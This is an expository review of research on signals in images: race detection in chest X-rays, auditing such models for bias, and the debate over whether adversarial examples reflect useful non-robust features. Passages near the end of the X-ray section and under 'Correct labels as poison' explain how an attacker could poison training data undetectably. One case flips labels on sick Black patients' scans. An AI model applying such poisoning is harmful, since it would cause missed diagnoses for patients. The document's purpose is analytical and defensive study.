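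A more serious objection is that hospitals might take X-rays of different groups in different ways. Technicians choose the X-ray tube's voltage and the exposure, and both affect the greys in the image. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced each image to a count of the pixels in each shade of grey. This discards every shape, yet a model given only the counts could distinguish Black patients from all others with an AUC of up to 0.77. The counts still partly reflect a person's build, because a larger body absorbs more of the beam.

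The same team then tested the settings directly by training networks on full images from a single scanner model, all taken at one tube voltage and within a narrow range of exposures. The AUC for race was 0.99, the same as without these restrictions. The networks could not have used voltage to identify race, because it was the same for every patient, so this is good evidence that voltage is not the main source of the signal. The evidence on exposure is a little weaker, because the permitted range still ran from 1 to 4 units. The networks also put patients in the right body-mass index category only about 48% of the time, which makes it less likely that they recognised race through body size.

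These controls left out the direction of the X-ray beam. Staff usually send it through a patient from back to front, but often from front to back at the bedside when a patient is too ill to stand. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) report in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* that such technical choices contributed a good deal to race detection in a 2024 study by Lotter. This does not contradict Burns and colleagues, because a network can use the beam's direction when it varies between groups and still do well without it.

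*RadDiff* (2026) goes further and attributes race prediction "largely" to non-biological causes. Its researchers trained a classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays, picked out the ones it confidently labelled White or Asian, and had an AI system describe how the two sets differed. One description that fitted the Asian set better was a small collapsed area at the top of the right lung. But the classifier may not have used the differences that the AI system described. The researchers had not matched the groups for disease, so differences in disease would have turned up whether or not the classifier relied on them. The method also favours features that radiologists have words for, so it may miss the signal if that signal survives in images that radiologists cannot recognise as X-rays.

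The equipment and procedure probably supply part of the signal, but none of these studies has found a source that accounts for an AUC of 0.97.

### Containing a trait and using it

A classifier trained to find disease might also learn to detect a patient's race, which could influence its diagnoses. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, a 2021 study, had given a reason for concern by showing that chest X-ray models wrongly classified Black patients as healthy more often than White patients.

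Gichoya's team tested whether disease classifiers contain information about race. They took a network trained to detect disease and replaced its last layer, which turns features into an answer, with a new one trained to predict race. They kept the rest of the network frozen, so the new layer could predict race only if the existing features contained information about it. The team found that they did and concluded that such models are at risk of using that information.

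Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed that the test cannot support that conclusion. Suppose, for example, that a network computes two independent features, a and b, that vary equally. Its score for disease is a + b, and a − b happens to predict race. Both features help with both tasks, so a new last layer would predict race well. But raising a and lowering b by the same amount changes the prediction of race without changing the disease score, so the network contains information about race but does not use it to score disease.

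Glocker and colleagues then ran the test on four networks, two of which could not have learned anything about race in X-rays. One had learned only to classify everyday photographs, and the other was untrained, with random weights.

| Network that supplied the features | AUC for race on CheXpert |
|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 to 0.80 |
| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77 to 0.79 |
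| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 to 0.79 |
| Random weights | 0.67 to 0.75 |

The disease network's features predicted race no better than those of the network trained on photographs. The disease network's features contain information about race because the X-rays do, and almost any way of processing an X-ray preserves some of it. When the team trained a network on race directly, along with sex and disease, the AUC for race was about 0.17 higher. So training on disease had not taught the network to extract as much information about race as it could have.

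They also looked for signs that the model actually used race. First, they resampled the test images so that the racial groups matched in age and in the rate of each disease. On CheXpert, the gap between groups disappeared for the label "no finding", which means that an X-ray looks healthy. The rate of false "healthy" answers for Black patients fell from 23% to the target of 20%. A gap remained for fluid around the lungs, which the model detected in 72% of Black patients who had it, compared with 78% of White and 80% of Asian patients.

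Second, the network trained on race, sex and disease together detected disease no better than the one trained on disease alone, so knowing a patient's race did not help. Third, Glocker and colleagues plotted the features and found that the directions separating the races were mostly different from the direction separating sick from healthy, much as in the example with a and b. Some statistical tests found links between race and the disease scores. Overall, they found no strong evidence that the models used race, but they warn that their plots could miss a weak effect.

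Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, concluded instead that models do take demographic shortcuts. They trained thousands of models with different settings and compared how much information about a trait each one retained with how unequal its errors were. The correlation was 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs, and 0.81 for age and an enlarged heart. However, a training setting that makes a network retain more about race might also change its errors in some other way. More persuasively, models they had trained to discard demographic information had the smallest error gaps, on average, when tested on other hospitals' images.

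*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for many of the gaps. It tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals and found no significant difference in AUC between racial groups for any model at either hospital. However, using the same threshold for all groups often produced different false-alarm rates. In Boston, the rates differed significantly for 107 models, and in the median model the gap between the highest and lowest groups was 12 false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays. At Stanford, they differed significantly for 54 models, with a median gap of 6.

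The model ranks patients equally well within each group, but when one group's scores are slightly higher overall, a single threshold flags a larger share of that group, both with and without the disease. Among Boston patients under 40, the median model raised false alarms on 28 of 100 White patients' images and 13 of 100 Hispanic patients' images. It also caught the disease in 70 of 100 White patients' images that showed it, but in only 50 of 100 such images from Hispanic patients.

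The gap in false alarms was about as large when the features came from a network with random weights, so learning to recognise race in earlier training cannot be the cause. The models may still use race, because Lotfinia's team trained a last layer on top of the random features, and Glocker and colleagues found that even random features carry some information about race. Lotfinia and colleagues say that the cause of such a gap cannot be identified from the gap itself.

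### What a reviewer cannot check

Suppose a model misses the fluid around a Black patient's lung. A radiologist may see the fluid on the scan and realise that the model was wrong. But she cannot see the signal for race, so she cannot tell whether it lowered the model's score or whether the fluid was just too faint for the model to detect. A heat map would not help much, since the lungs carry information about race as well as disease. In principle an engineer could change only the signal for race and see whether the diagnosis changed, but nobody could confirm by eye that nothing else in the image had changed.

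An auditor therefore has to compare many patients, which requires knowing their race. Gichoya and colleagues recommend that medical image collections record patients' race. Deleting race from the records makes a model harder to check and does not stop it from detecting race.

Such comparisons can easily mislead. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant difference in AUC by race within any single hospital, but when they pooled patients from all the hospitals, the AUC differed significantly by race in 40 of the 117 models. The hospitals had different racial mixes, so a difference between hospitals looked like a difference between races. Counting images instead of patients can also mislead, because a model tends to make the same error on several images of one person. When the team shuffled the race labels at random, so that any difference was due to chance, 52% of the comparisons of false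 alarms still looked significant if they counted images, compared with the expected 5% if they counted patients.

A good result at one hospital may also not hold at another. In five of the 16 combinations of disease and trait that Yang and colleagues examined, the models with the smallest gaps at the original hospital tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. They note that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require testing on outside data and relies on the developer's own assessment.

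Engineers can weaken the signal for race somewhat. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that training on randomly altered images reduced the gap in error rates between racial groups by about 5%. Sutariya and Petersen cropped images to a box around the lungs. On outside data, this lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis, but on data from the original hospital it made no difference. Blacking out everything beyond the lungs lowered the AUC for race on outside data to 0.57, but it also lowered the AUC for diagnosis from 0.74 to 0.70.

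An attacker who wants to mislead a model about a single scan has little use for the race signal, since it is simpler to attack the disease score directly. The signal is more useful for poisoning the training data. The white-square backdoor requires an attacker to add the square to later images, whereas the race signal is already in every X-ray. An attacker who could change only the training labels might mark some sick Black patients as healthy, and training would then push the network to lower its disease score when it detected that signal. If 5% of patients were Black and the model missed an extra 20% of the disease among them, its overall detection rate would fall by only about one percentage point. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with the images, because only the labels had been changed.

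Comparing the groups would expose this only if the test labels were correct. If the labels came from the same altered records, the model's wrong answers would count as right. The same thing can happen without an attacker. Glocker and colleagues point out that doctors may have systematically misdiagnosed some groups in the past, and a model trained on their diagnoses can learn to repeat the error. Resampling the test set does not correct the labels, so someone would have to label the scans again.

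## Learning from images that look mislabelled to people

The retina and X-ray classifiers use patterns that doctors miss but that do vary with sex or race. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the tiny changes an attacker makes to a picture also contain real evidence about the class. These changes look like noise to people, and earlier researchers tended to treat adversarial examples as faults of the network, caused by too little training data or by the large number of pixels. Ilyas and colleagues tested their idea by training networks on pictures whose labels look wrong to any person.

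### What counts as a useful feature

They first defined "useful" and "robust" features for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The value of a feature f on an input x is f(x), scaled so that it averages 0 over the data and its square averages 1. E[…] means the average over the data, and Δ(x) is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make to x, such as all shifts of up to 0.06 per measurement.

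- A feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero. In words, its sign tends to agree with the label.
- A feature is robustly useful if E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero. It still tends to agree with the label after the attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input.
- A useful non-robust feature has a first average clearly above zero and a second average below zero. It helps on ordinary data, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

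The earlier example with 10,000 faint measurements and one plain one contains both kinds.

| Feature | Average of y · f(x) | Worst case after shifts of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| One faint measurement | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Sum of all 10,000 faint measurements | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| The plain measurement | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Whether the sum is a robust feature depends on how large the attacker's shifts can be. If each shift were limited to 0.02, the sum's worst-case average would be 0.32, and the sum would be robust.

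Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls this definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that gives the same values on real data. For example, a feature could measure the shape of an animal's ears plus some quantity that is always zero in real photographs but that an attacker can change. This combined feature is useful because it equals the ear feature on real photographs, and it is non-robust because an attacker can reverse it. Yet all its information comes from the ear shape rather than the added quantity.

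Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such features, so their argument depends on the experiment. The experiment would have failed if attacks changed only empty quantities like this one.

### Relabelling altered photographs

They began by training an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including birds, cats, deer and dogs. For each training photograph x they chose a target class t. They then looked for the altered photograph x′ that the network would most readily assign to t:

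x′ = the picture with the lowest loss L(x′, t) among all pictures within distance ε of x.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the limit, ε, was 0.5 on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so a change of 0.5 spread evenly moves each by a little over two of the 255 brightness steps. The search repeated the gradient step described earlier 100 times and kept the picture within the limit throughout.

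Next they replaced the altered picture's true label with t. A photograph of a deer might now carry the label "dog", which would look wrong to a person. Finally, they trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on untouched photographs with the correct labels.

In one version, they chose the target class t at random for each picture. In the other, t was always the next class on the list, so every bird was labelled "cat" and every deer was labelled "dog".

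| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With fixed targets, the new network reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, even though a person would have rejected the label on every picture it was trained on. The results held up on a second set of test photographs that other researchers had collected later, with 55% accuracy for random targets and 44% for fixed ones.

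Restricted ImageNet sorts photographs into nine groups, such as dogs, birds and insects. Accuracy on it is harder to judge because 118 of the 203 original categories are dogs. If the test photographs follow the same proportions, a classifier that labelled every photograph "dog" would be right 58% of the time. The altered pictures did not train the network to do that, since most of the dogs in them carried another label, but the CIFAR-10 result is still clearer.

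The new network did much better than guessing on real photographs, so the changes must contain something that real photographs of dogs contain too. If the changes had been meaningless speckle that produced the answer "dog" only because of a flaw in the first network, the new network would have learned to associate that speckle with dogs. It would then have done no better than guessing on real photographs of dogs, which don't contain the speckle.

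### Visible features that leak

In 2019 the online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these claims. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces the six comments that the journal published with the original team's replies. Two of the commenters, both sceptical at first, independently rebuilt the experiment and got it to work.

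In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the new network might have learned from ordinary visible features. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) answers with the example of a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attacker can change it by only 0.1, so it is clearly robust. With random labels, half the pictures labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature averages 0 and does not predict the label. But the attack pushes the feature towards the new label in every picture, so that it averages +0.1 among pictures labelled "cat" and −0.1 among those labelled "dog". A network can learn from that small difference, and the same feature is strong in real photographs.

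To measure this leak, Goh took ten provably robust features from a simple classifier and trained a new classifier on the altered pictures using only those features. With random targets, it was right on 23.5% of ordinary photographs. The right comparison for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, not the 88% he uses, which appears to be the figure for restricted ImageNet. By that comparison, the ten features could account for about a quarter of the improvement over guessing. The true share may be larger, because a deep network could have other robust features that leak.

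With fixed targets, the same test gave 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. In a version with only cats and dogs, every picture labelled "dog" shows a cat, so the feature is +0.9 where it should be −1. No permitted change can reverse its sign, so a network that relied on this feature would fail on real photographs. Although lower, the 43.7% is therefore stronger evidence than the 63.3%, because visible features could only have reduced it. Engstrom and colleagues call the concern valid and say it was one of their main reasons for building the fixed-target version.

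The fixed-target pictures also show which kind of feature a network relies on more when it can use either. A network could fit them by learning that anything that looks like a deer is a "dog", or that anything with the faint features of a dog is a "dog". For an untouched photograph of a deer, the first rule gives "dog" and the second gives "deer". Ilyas and colleagues found that the network gave the true class for 43.7% of the test photographs and the next class on the list for 16.2%, so it relied on the faint features more often.

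As a control, the researchers rebuilt the pictures using a network trained to resist small changes, whose answers the attack can hardly change. A new network trained on those pictures gave the true class only 5.8% of the time and the next class 65.5%. So relabelling alone does not produce the effect.

Later results vary more than the original numbers suggest. With fixed targets, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reported 33.4%, while *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) reported 21.9%. Nakkiran limited the attack in two ways. When he limited the total distance, the new network gave the true class for 33.2% of photographs and the next class for 27.3%. When he instead let each pixel value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps, it gave the true class for 23.7% and the next class for 40.4%. The network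 learned something from the faint features every time, but under the per-pixel limit the visible features had more influence.

*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* shows mathematically that the changes contain enough information about the classes for a network to learn from, even when they affect only a few pixels. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and training examples that do not overlap. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea to medical images.

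### Correct labels as poison

Nakkiran pointed out that the experiment can be adapted to poison training data. In the fixed-target set, photographs of deer contain faint dog features and carry the label "dog". If an attacker keeps the altered pictures but restores the true labels, these photographs are labelled "deer", and a network trained on them learns that dog features mean "deer". It then classifies real dogs as deer and, in the same way, real cats as birds.

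He did not need to run a separate experiment, because renaming the classes does not affect what a network can learn. The figures from the original experiment apply here too, so the network would give the attacker's wrong class for 43.7% of photographs and the right one for only 16.2%.

Unlike the X-ray poisoning example, which used genuine images with false labels, this attack uses correct labels and altered pictures that look untouched, so someone who checked every picture would find nothing wrong. But the attacker must alter every training picture, and the owner would notice the damage as soon as they tested the network on clean photographs.

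### Attacks that teach nothing

Nakkiran's main objection was that some adversarial examples contain no useful features at all. When a standard attack turns a dog into an airplane, it may make the picture slightly bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. He wanted an attack without such hints, so he trained ten more networks on the same task and changed what the attacker minimises:

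L(f, x′, t) + the average of L(fᵢ, x′, y) over the ten other networks fᵢ.

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the false class t, while the second keeps the other ten networks on the true class y. A real feature of airplanes would affect all the networks, so the attacker has to find a change that affects only f.

| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
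| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the altered pictures gives the true class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network gives the next class on the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The attack almost always worked on the network he designed it for but almost never on a new network, even though the new network was not among the ten. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these pictures, the network trained on them learned only the visible rule that deer are "dogs" and learned nothing from the changes.

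Nakkiran also built a task whose data have no fragile features by any reasonable definition. Every picture is all white or all black, with slight noise in the pixels, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple classifier that checks whether the picture is light or dark can withstand very large changes. But when Nakkiran trained a deep network until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, changes one-ninetieth as large flipped its answer on almost every test picture. To fit a white picture labelled "black", the network has to change its answer abruptly between nearly identical pictures. When he stopped training before the network had memorised the wrong labels, it was robust.

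Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had not meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They describe two possibilities. Attacks may exploit faults such as overfitting, in which case better training would eventually eliminate them, or they may reverse features that really help with classification, in which case they would remain possible even with faultless training. Nakkiran thinks both are true, and the team agrees. They defend the narrower claim that fixing the faults will not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples.

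The title of their paper, which says that adversarial examples are not bugs, makes a broader claim than that. But neither of Nakkiran's results undermines the narrower one, and his repetition of the experiment supports it.

### Is the new network just copying the old one?

The new network never receives the true labels, so it can learn about them only through the first network, which chose the changes. Engstrom and colleagues summarise a comment by Eric Wallace showing that this can happen without any attack. He trained a second network only on a first network's mistakes, or only on its answers to pictures from an unrelated collection. In both cases the second network did well on the real task.

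In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues explain this with an example. A moderately good network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse in a field "frog". A second network trained on that mistake learns that green suggests a frog, which is often true. They argue that the second network copies features in both experiments, as they had originally proposed. It cannot be copying the first network's weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs.

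This answer seems right, because a feature copied from another network would help on real photographs only if it also predicted the class there. But Wallace's results mean that learning from wrong labels is not unique to adversarial examples. A network trained on another network's labels can pick up what that network has learned, whether or not anyone has altered the pictures.

### Why an attack on one network works on another

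Ilyas and colleagues proposed that attacks transfer because networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile features. To test this, they trained five network designs on fixed-target pictures made with one network. The designs that learned most from the pictures were also fooled most often by attacks on that network. Five designs are not many, but Nakkiran's attack, which hardly transfers and produces pictures from which networks learn almost nothing, fell on the same line when Engstrom and colleagues added it to their graph of these results.

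However, networks can also share a weakness that carries no information about the class. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, traced one such weakness to the way networks store features. A network often has more features to represent than numbers to store them in, so the features have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. For example, one common design for classifying photographs distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 numbers.

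A small example shows how an attacker can use the overlap. Suppose a network must find which of four classes, A, B, C and D, has the most evidence, but can store only two numbers. It stores A minus C and B minus D, which works well as long as most inputs contain evidence for only one or two classes. Suppose an input has 0.50 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C and D, and an attacker can change each value by up to 0.06. The attacker lowers A to 0.44, raises B to 0.39 and raises C to 0.06. A still has the most evidence, but the stored numbers are now 0.38 and 0.39, so the network outputs B.

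The evidence for C was irrelevant to the choice between A and B. The attack works only because this network happens to store A and C together. It would work on any other network that does the same, but not on one that stores A with D and B with C.

In artificial tasks of this sort, Stevinson and colleagues could calculate the best attack from how a network had arranged its features, and the attacks they found by following the gradient closely matched it. Transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements became more alike. Correlations in the training data influence the arrangement, so networks trained on similar data tend to arrange their features similarly. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, and as an addition to the feature-based account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are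 Superposition* (2025) likewise concludes that superposition is at least one of the causes.

So transfer alone does not prove that an attack uses a predictive feature. The relabelling experiment is better evidence, because the new network has to classify real photographs correctly.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the usefulness of fragile features also depends on how a network is trained. The researchers made pictures that contained only the fragile features of a network trained with labels. They then trained networks on these pictures in several ways and fitted a simple classifier on top of each. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, training with labels preserved 65% of the accuracy that the same method reached on ordinary pictures. Training a network to remove noise from pictures preserved 14%. Contrastive learning,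 in which a network learns to recognise two altered versions of one picture as the same, preserved 7%. When the pictures contained only robust features, all three methods preserved between 78% and 88%.

From this they conclude that the fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of training rather than real features. That seems too strong. Training without labels doesn't reward a network for picking up a faint pattern that predicts the label, whereas a classifier is trained only to predict the label. But their results do limit the explanation of why attacks transfer. Attacks transferred well between different designs trained with labels, and poorly between networks of the same design trained in different ways. An attacker building a substitute for a hidden classifier should therefore care more about how the classifier was trained than about its design.

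An attacker can also improve the substitute by training it to resist small changes, which Springer and colleagues report makes attacks transfer better. They think that many fragile features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and are not separate oddities of the dataset. To check this, they took networks trained on fixed-target pictures and tested them on photographs rebuilt to contain only robust features. On CIFAR-10, the networks were right 11% to 14% of the time, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, they were right 22% to 24% of the time, about twice the rate the paper gives for guessing. Fragile and robust features therefore seem to overlap, but the evidence from CIFAR-10 is slight.

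*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) argues that the changes to the images contain features that people could identify, which would partly explain why a network can learn from them. If so, the changes would be less unfamiliar to people than they look, but they would still predict the class.

### Sorting attacks with four more networks

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many attacks use shared features and how many exploit a quirk of one network. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design and data but different random starting weights. They gave these four the original picture and the altered one, and averaged the four outputs for each picture. They then divided the distance between the two averages by the typical distance between ordinary photographs of the two classes.

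A score near 1 means the change affected the other four networks about as much as swapping the picture for a real one of the false class. A score near 0 means the change barely affected them, so the attack probably depends on a peculiarity of the attacked network. Crawford's group calls the low-scoring cases adversarial bugs. On CIFAR-10, the share of bugs among successful attacks fell sharply as the permitted change grew.

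| Largest change to a pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Attacks scoring below 0.01 | Attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

They checked in two ways that the low-scoring attacks really are different. First, they repeated the relabelling experiment with attacks designed not to transfer, following Nakkiran's method. The new networks learned almost nothing from these pictures, reaching 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for the standard attack.

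The second check used augmentation, in which engineers randomly change pictures during training, often by flipping them, cropping them, rotating them slightly or shifting their colours. Augmentation teaches a network that a flipped cat is still a cat. A feature the network has learned from the data should therefore survive such changes, while a quirk that depends on the exact pixels may not.

Crawford and colleagues applied these changes to pictures they had attacked. The false label remained on 95.1% of the pictures from a standard attack, but on only 3.9% of those from the non-transferring attack. Pictures from the non-transferring attack went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time. A defender could in principle remove many of these bugs by slightly cropping or rotating each picture before classifying it. That would do little against the standard attack, and an attacker who knew about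 the defence could plan for it.

The percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. With the smallest changes, bugs make up 23% of successful attacks at a cut-off of 0.01 and 64% at 0.10. Crawford's group says the two kinds probably lie on a continuous scale.

The table also describes only what the standard attack finds. At 8/255 almost none of that attack's successes are bugs, yet Nakkiran's attack succeeded 98.6% of the time at the same size without using shared features. Bugs still exist when the attacker may make larger changes, but the standard attack follows the gradient, which leads to the features instead.

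### How much of the problem comes from features

Multiplying these shares by the number of successful attacks gives a rough idea of how much damage the features do. The network classified 94.1% of photographs correctly before the attack. If we count every attack with a score of at least 0.10 as using shared features, such attacks make the network misclassify about 10% of all photographs when each pixel value may change by one step. The figure rises to about 55% at three steps and 93% at eight.

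These estimates are probably upper limits. A score just above 0.10 means the other networks reacted only a little, and some of what the networks share may be a similar way of storing features rather than a pattern that predicts the class. The relabelling experiment proves that useful fragile features exist and that standard attacks change them, but it does not give their exact share. Most of the evidence comes from a few collections of small photographs. Still, fragile features seem to explain most of what standard attacks do once the permitted change reaches about five steps, though they may explain less than half for the smallest changes.

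Crawford and colleagues also tested whether repairing the bugs would solve the problem. They noticed that the bugs lie in narrow dips of the loss, where a slight change to the picture restores the right answer. So they trained a network with sharpness-aware minimisation, which keeps the loss low even when the weights shift slightly and tends to smooth out such dips. With changes of one step, the share of bugs among successful attacks fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, and accuracy under attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1%.

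With changes of three steps, however, accuracy under attack rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%. On average, it took a change of just over three steps to alter the shared features, the same as for the ordinary network. Removing many of the bugs made the network harder to fool with the faintest changes, but the fragile features were still just as easy to reverse.

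## What people and models make of the same images

The faint changes in the relabelling experiment look like noise to people, yet a network can learn to classify real photographs from them. This does not prove that people are insensitive to the changes. Someone can miss a change and still lean slightly towards the answer it favours, or see it plainly and ignore it. So it matters whether an experiment tests if people notice a change, are biased by it, or give a different answer because of it.

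*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing altered images on people, compared how easily people spotted an alteration with how many of four networks the alteration fooled. For most attacks, it found no clear relation between the two.

### A glimpse of a photograph

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether adversarial examples influence people in conditions where people already make mistakes. They showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random high-contrast patterns. Participants then pressed a button to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

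The researchers made the perturbations by attacking ten networks at once, since a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also gave each network an added first layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. The perturbation changed pixels by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps. People could see a change that large, but with enough time they would generally still name the right animal.

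As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept the amount of noise the same but no longer lined it up with the picture. The flipped version changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the aligned attacks fooled them on 57% to 89%.

People also made more mistakes with the aligned version than with the flipped one. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that the error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher for the 38 people tested in this way.

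Elsayed's team also tested whether the aligned perturbation worked only by hiding useful features, such as a cat's ears. They showed people pictures for which neither answer was correct. A participant might glimpse an airplane, altered towards "dog" by up to 40 steps, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three pairs of classes, people chose the attacker's class more than half the time. Hiding part of an airplane would not make it look more like a dog than a cat, so the perturbation must have added some evidence for "dog".

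Veerabadran and colleagues accept that a perturbation this large may cover up details people need, which may still explain part of the extra errors. When they repeated the test on cats and dogs with no time limit, 50 people made errors on 13.5% of the aligned pictures and 8.9% of the flipped ones.

### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

Their main experiments used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness steps, and gave people unlimited time to look. In the most convincing one, 389 participants each compared two copies of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, with one copy altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The researchers asked which copy looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck.

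Asking the question both ways controls for a preference for the sharper or less distorted copy. Someone who always chose that copy would be right on one question and wrong on the other, and so would score 50%.

With changes of only 2 steps, people chose the copy that the attack favoured 52% of the time, while a network that was not used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. If each person independently had a 52% chance of choosing that copy, a majority vote would need nearly 700 people to choose it as reliably as the network did.

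The bias grew with the size of the change, but participants who had to classify a single altered picture made few mistakes even at 16 steps. The faint evidence therefore influences people, but the visible object influences them more.

Some of this evidence may lie in outlines. The researchers made perturbations with two kinds of network. A convolutional network applies small filters across the picture, while a self-attention network can compare distant parts of it directly. People shown both kinds of altered picture chose the self-attention one as more like the false class 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The self-attention perturbations followed edges more closely, and people tended to choose the picture whose perturbation had stronger edges, although the correlation was only 0.16. This fits the suggestion by Springer and colleagues that fragile features overlap with parts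 of objects people recognise.

Veerabadran's team worry that someone could use such changes to influence a large audience, since an effect too weak to matter for one viewer can add up over millions. But they tested only whether a perturbation made a picture look more like some object, not whether it could, for example, make a politician look more trustworthy.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a machine had labeled a picture. They recruited 1,800 people for eight experiments and let them look at each picture until they answered. Most of the changes to the pictures were easy to see. The pictures included abstract patterns that a network labeled as objects with high confidence, handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels altered, photographs with a small patch of noise near the edge, and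 computer-drawn objects with misleading textures.

In the first experiment, participants chose between the machine's label for an abstract pattern and a label taken at random from another pattern. They chose the machine's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants chose it more often than they would have by chance. From all eight experiments, Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify even these images.

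Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to measuring agreement by counting the people who beat chance. In one of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, participants matched 48 pictures to 48 labels. Guessing gives one match on average, so two matches were enough to count as agreeing with the machine. Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of participants agreed, but by their method about 45% would have counted as agreeing if they had guessed without seeing the pictures. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on at least half of the pictures.

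The average agreement, which Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the original data, gives a better idea of the effect.

| Task | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract pattern: machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract pattern: machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract pattern: all 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Altered digit: nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
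| Photograph with a noisy patch: two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
| Object with a misleading texture: two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

Even in the first experiment, the 98% is generous. It falls to 81.2% if we count only people whose scores were too high to put down to luck, according to the blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*.

How often people agree with the network also depends on which wrong labels they are offered. One abstract pattern contains a glowing orange curve, and the network labels it a volcano. People can easily guess that label if the alternatives are random objects, but it is harder if they are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Dujmović's team tested ten of the patterns with four labels each, so guessing would give 25% agreement. People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, and 28.5% when the alternatives shared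 some visible feature of the pattern. The network had been more than 99% confident when choosing among all 1,000 of its labels.

A forced choice can show that people pick up some information about the machine's label from an image, but not that they would have thought of that label themselves. If the other options are easy to reject, people can choose the machine's label because of a vague resemblance, and their choice can look like recognition.

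Asking people to describe what they perceive can lead to the opposite mistake, because it can miss much of what they have picked up. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, studied distorted voice commands that a speech-recognition program could understand. When earlier researchers asked people to transcribe such commands, nobody could, so the commands seemed meaningless to people. Yet Lepori and Firestone's listeners could tell the commands from the same recordings played backwards. They could also supply the last word of a familiar phrase and solve simple sums when these were spoken in the distorted voice.

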